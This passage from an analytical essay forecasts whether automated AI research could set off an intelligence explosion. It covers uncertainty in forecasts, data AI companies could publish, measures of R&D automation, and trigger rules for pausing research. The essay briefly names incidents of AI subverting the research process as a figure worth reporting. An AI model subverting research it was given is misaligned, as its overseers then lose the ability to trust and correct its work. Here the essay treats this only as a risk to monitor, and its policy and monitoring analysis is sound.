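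But small errors in the probabilities also multiply. If each of the four should have been ten percentage points higher, the answer would be about 24%. The chain also leaves out other routes to an intelligence explosion, such as a large one-time jump in the research workforce. If that jump produced an explosion in a fifth of the cases where acceleration didn't sustain itself, it would add about four percentage points.

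Conditional questions are also easy to answer wrongly. Someone who doubts that AI will automate research by 2030 has to imagine that it has and ask how that happened. Perhaps AI learned research judgement much faster than expected, which would also make a strong feedback loop more likely. A forecaster who kept their current view of the feedback loop would miss that connection.

Widening the range allows for mistakes that nobody has found. Lifland did this in December 2025, when he moved the late end of his 80% range for the automated coder from 2062, his model's result, to 2085. It is hard to decide how much to widen a range, but Farmer and Lafond's technology forecasts are one benchmark. Their squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would have produced. Allowing for errors that much larger would make a range about 40% wider, though that may be too little for AI.

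Forecasters also need to widen the early end of the range. Unknown factors could speed up progress as well as delay it, and forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. But a forecast so wide that it gives similar weight to every year from 2027 to 2100 offers little help in deciding what to do first.

### Figures that AI companies could publish

Better data could narrow the ranges. Cunningham and colleagues identify three large gaps in the data that AI companies could fill: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes directly to research, for example through its share of technical advances. They chose measures they think companies could feasibly publish.

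Companies could fill the first gap by publishing how much computing power they have used to train each model since 2024, including after initial training. Efficiency measurements at several scales would show how much of the progress depends on larger computers. On Tadepalli's figures, a reliable efficiency rate would help more than any other single number in judging whether an explosion is plausible, but it would not settle the question, because even the fastest fifth of rates led to an explosion in only 85% of draws.

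Spending figures matter because Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each research input by its share of spending. The inputs are staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. If staff and experiment compute each triple every year, they grow at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year. OpenAI's share of research compute devoted to coding inference, which represents the third input here, rose a hundredfold in six months, a rate of about 9.2 a year. The share of research spending that went to this inference is unpublished. If it averaged 1% over those months, total effort grew at a rate of about 1.2. If it averaged 10%, the rate was about 1.9. With efficiency tripling each year, the return to research would be 0.93 at the 1% share and 0.58 at the 10% share. The method assumes steady growth, which such a surge violates, so these figures only illustrate how the estimate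 depends on the spending share.

Companies could also publish their total research spending, adjusted for changes in input prices. Outsiders have no suitable price index, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. To measure AI's direct contribution, Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing AI on real problems in training language models and comparing the results of spending more on AI agents, on people and on mixed teams. They also want a randomised trial of how much productivity rises when staff receive a more capable model. That would measure the quantity behind their 15% threshold, which they can only infer from surveys and benchmark scores.

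Other proposed measures could show when automation is starting to change how a company works. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen, and recommend different ones to different organisations:

- **AI companies** could test AI on research tasks, survey their staff, and record how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what its permissions allow it to do.
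- **Governments** could collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. Suitable figures include the division of compute between uses, the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, and incidents in which AI subverts the research process.
- **Independent groups** could estimate researcher numbers and the use of compute from public sources, and supply survey questions and time-tracking software.

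Forecasters need several measures to judge whether AI is automating research, because each can change for other reasons. A company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because it has run short of money. A rising capital share could mean that AI is doing more of the work or that chips have become more expensive. If staff numbers fell while AI labour's share of spending rose and models improved faster, automation would be the more likely explanation.

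Many of the proposed measures concern human oversight, so they would do little to improve a forecast of timing. The figures on compute and capital are the most useful, because they would help supply the missing spending shares. But most of this information exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover how the companies use AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

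### Acting without a date

Some decisions don't need a precise forecast. If preparing for an explosion would prevent harm worth 20 times what the preparation costs, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. Someone who puts the probability at 15% and someone who puts it at 50% should then both prepare, without having to settle their disagreement. This reasoning suits cheap measures that take a long time to set up, such as emergency plans, reporting systems and ways to verify international agreements.

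Burdensome restrictions depend much more on the numbers. Tadepalli calculates that, at his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in his model. At the top of his 95% range, the reduction would have to be about 60%, so a government setting such a limit today could not tell whether it needed a slight restraint or a drastic one.

A forecaster can plan for several outcomes and use later evidence to choose which plans to follow. The table gives examples, some from Chan and colleagues' policy proposals.

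| Outcome | What observers would see | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | AI does more of the research, but models improve at the usual pace | Standard reports that make a later change easy to detect |
| One-time speed-up | The pace jumps, then levels off or falls | Faster safety testing and more capacity to review AI's work |
| Intelligence explosion | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, without faster growth in chips or staff | Rehearsed emergency plans and the ability to pause particular research workloads |

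Reporting systems are useful in every row, so they are a sensible place to start. A plan that helps only in an intelligence explosion needs a rule for when to activate it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that current proposals lack this, offering measures of automation without specifying what value would indicate too much risk. Anthropic, for example, has published figures on AI's role in its research but no thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits.

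The model behind the 19-month limit can help a forecaster choose a threshold, even if nobody knows e. For any positive e, the pace of progress doubles halfway to the limit and reaches ten times its starting level 90% of the way there. Going from double to ten times the starting pace therefore takes 80% as long as the first doubling did. If the pace doubled nine and a half months after full automation, about seven and a half months would remain before it reached the tenfold level, compared with more than two years if the doubling took almost three years.

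If a plan takes six months to carry out and measuring the pace of progress takes three, waiting for the pace to double would be too late. Acting when progress was 50% faster would leave almost 11 months in the quicker case, but a lower threshold produces more false alarms. METR has already estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, while people still run the research and the stock of chips is growing. The rule for when to act would need to specify which capabilities count, the comparison period, and how to allow for growth in staff and compute.

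Requiring two signals reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose each signal appears in 80% of intelligence explosions and 20% of other cases, and their errors are independent. Requiring both cuts false alarms from 20% to 4% of other cases, but catches only 64% of explosions. False alarms would fall by less if both signals relied on the same benchmark scores. Small, reversible steps can therefore start after one signal, while more disruptive steps wait for both.

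The people who will have to act should agree on these rules beforehand, including who takes the measurements and who can order a pause. A company under pressure to release a model would have a strong reason to reinterpret a vague threshold. Chan and colleagues argue that governments need to prepare early because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. They also warn that poorly designed powers could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. The rules should therefore limit what a trigger authorises and for how long.
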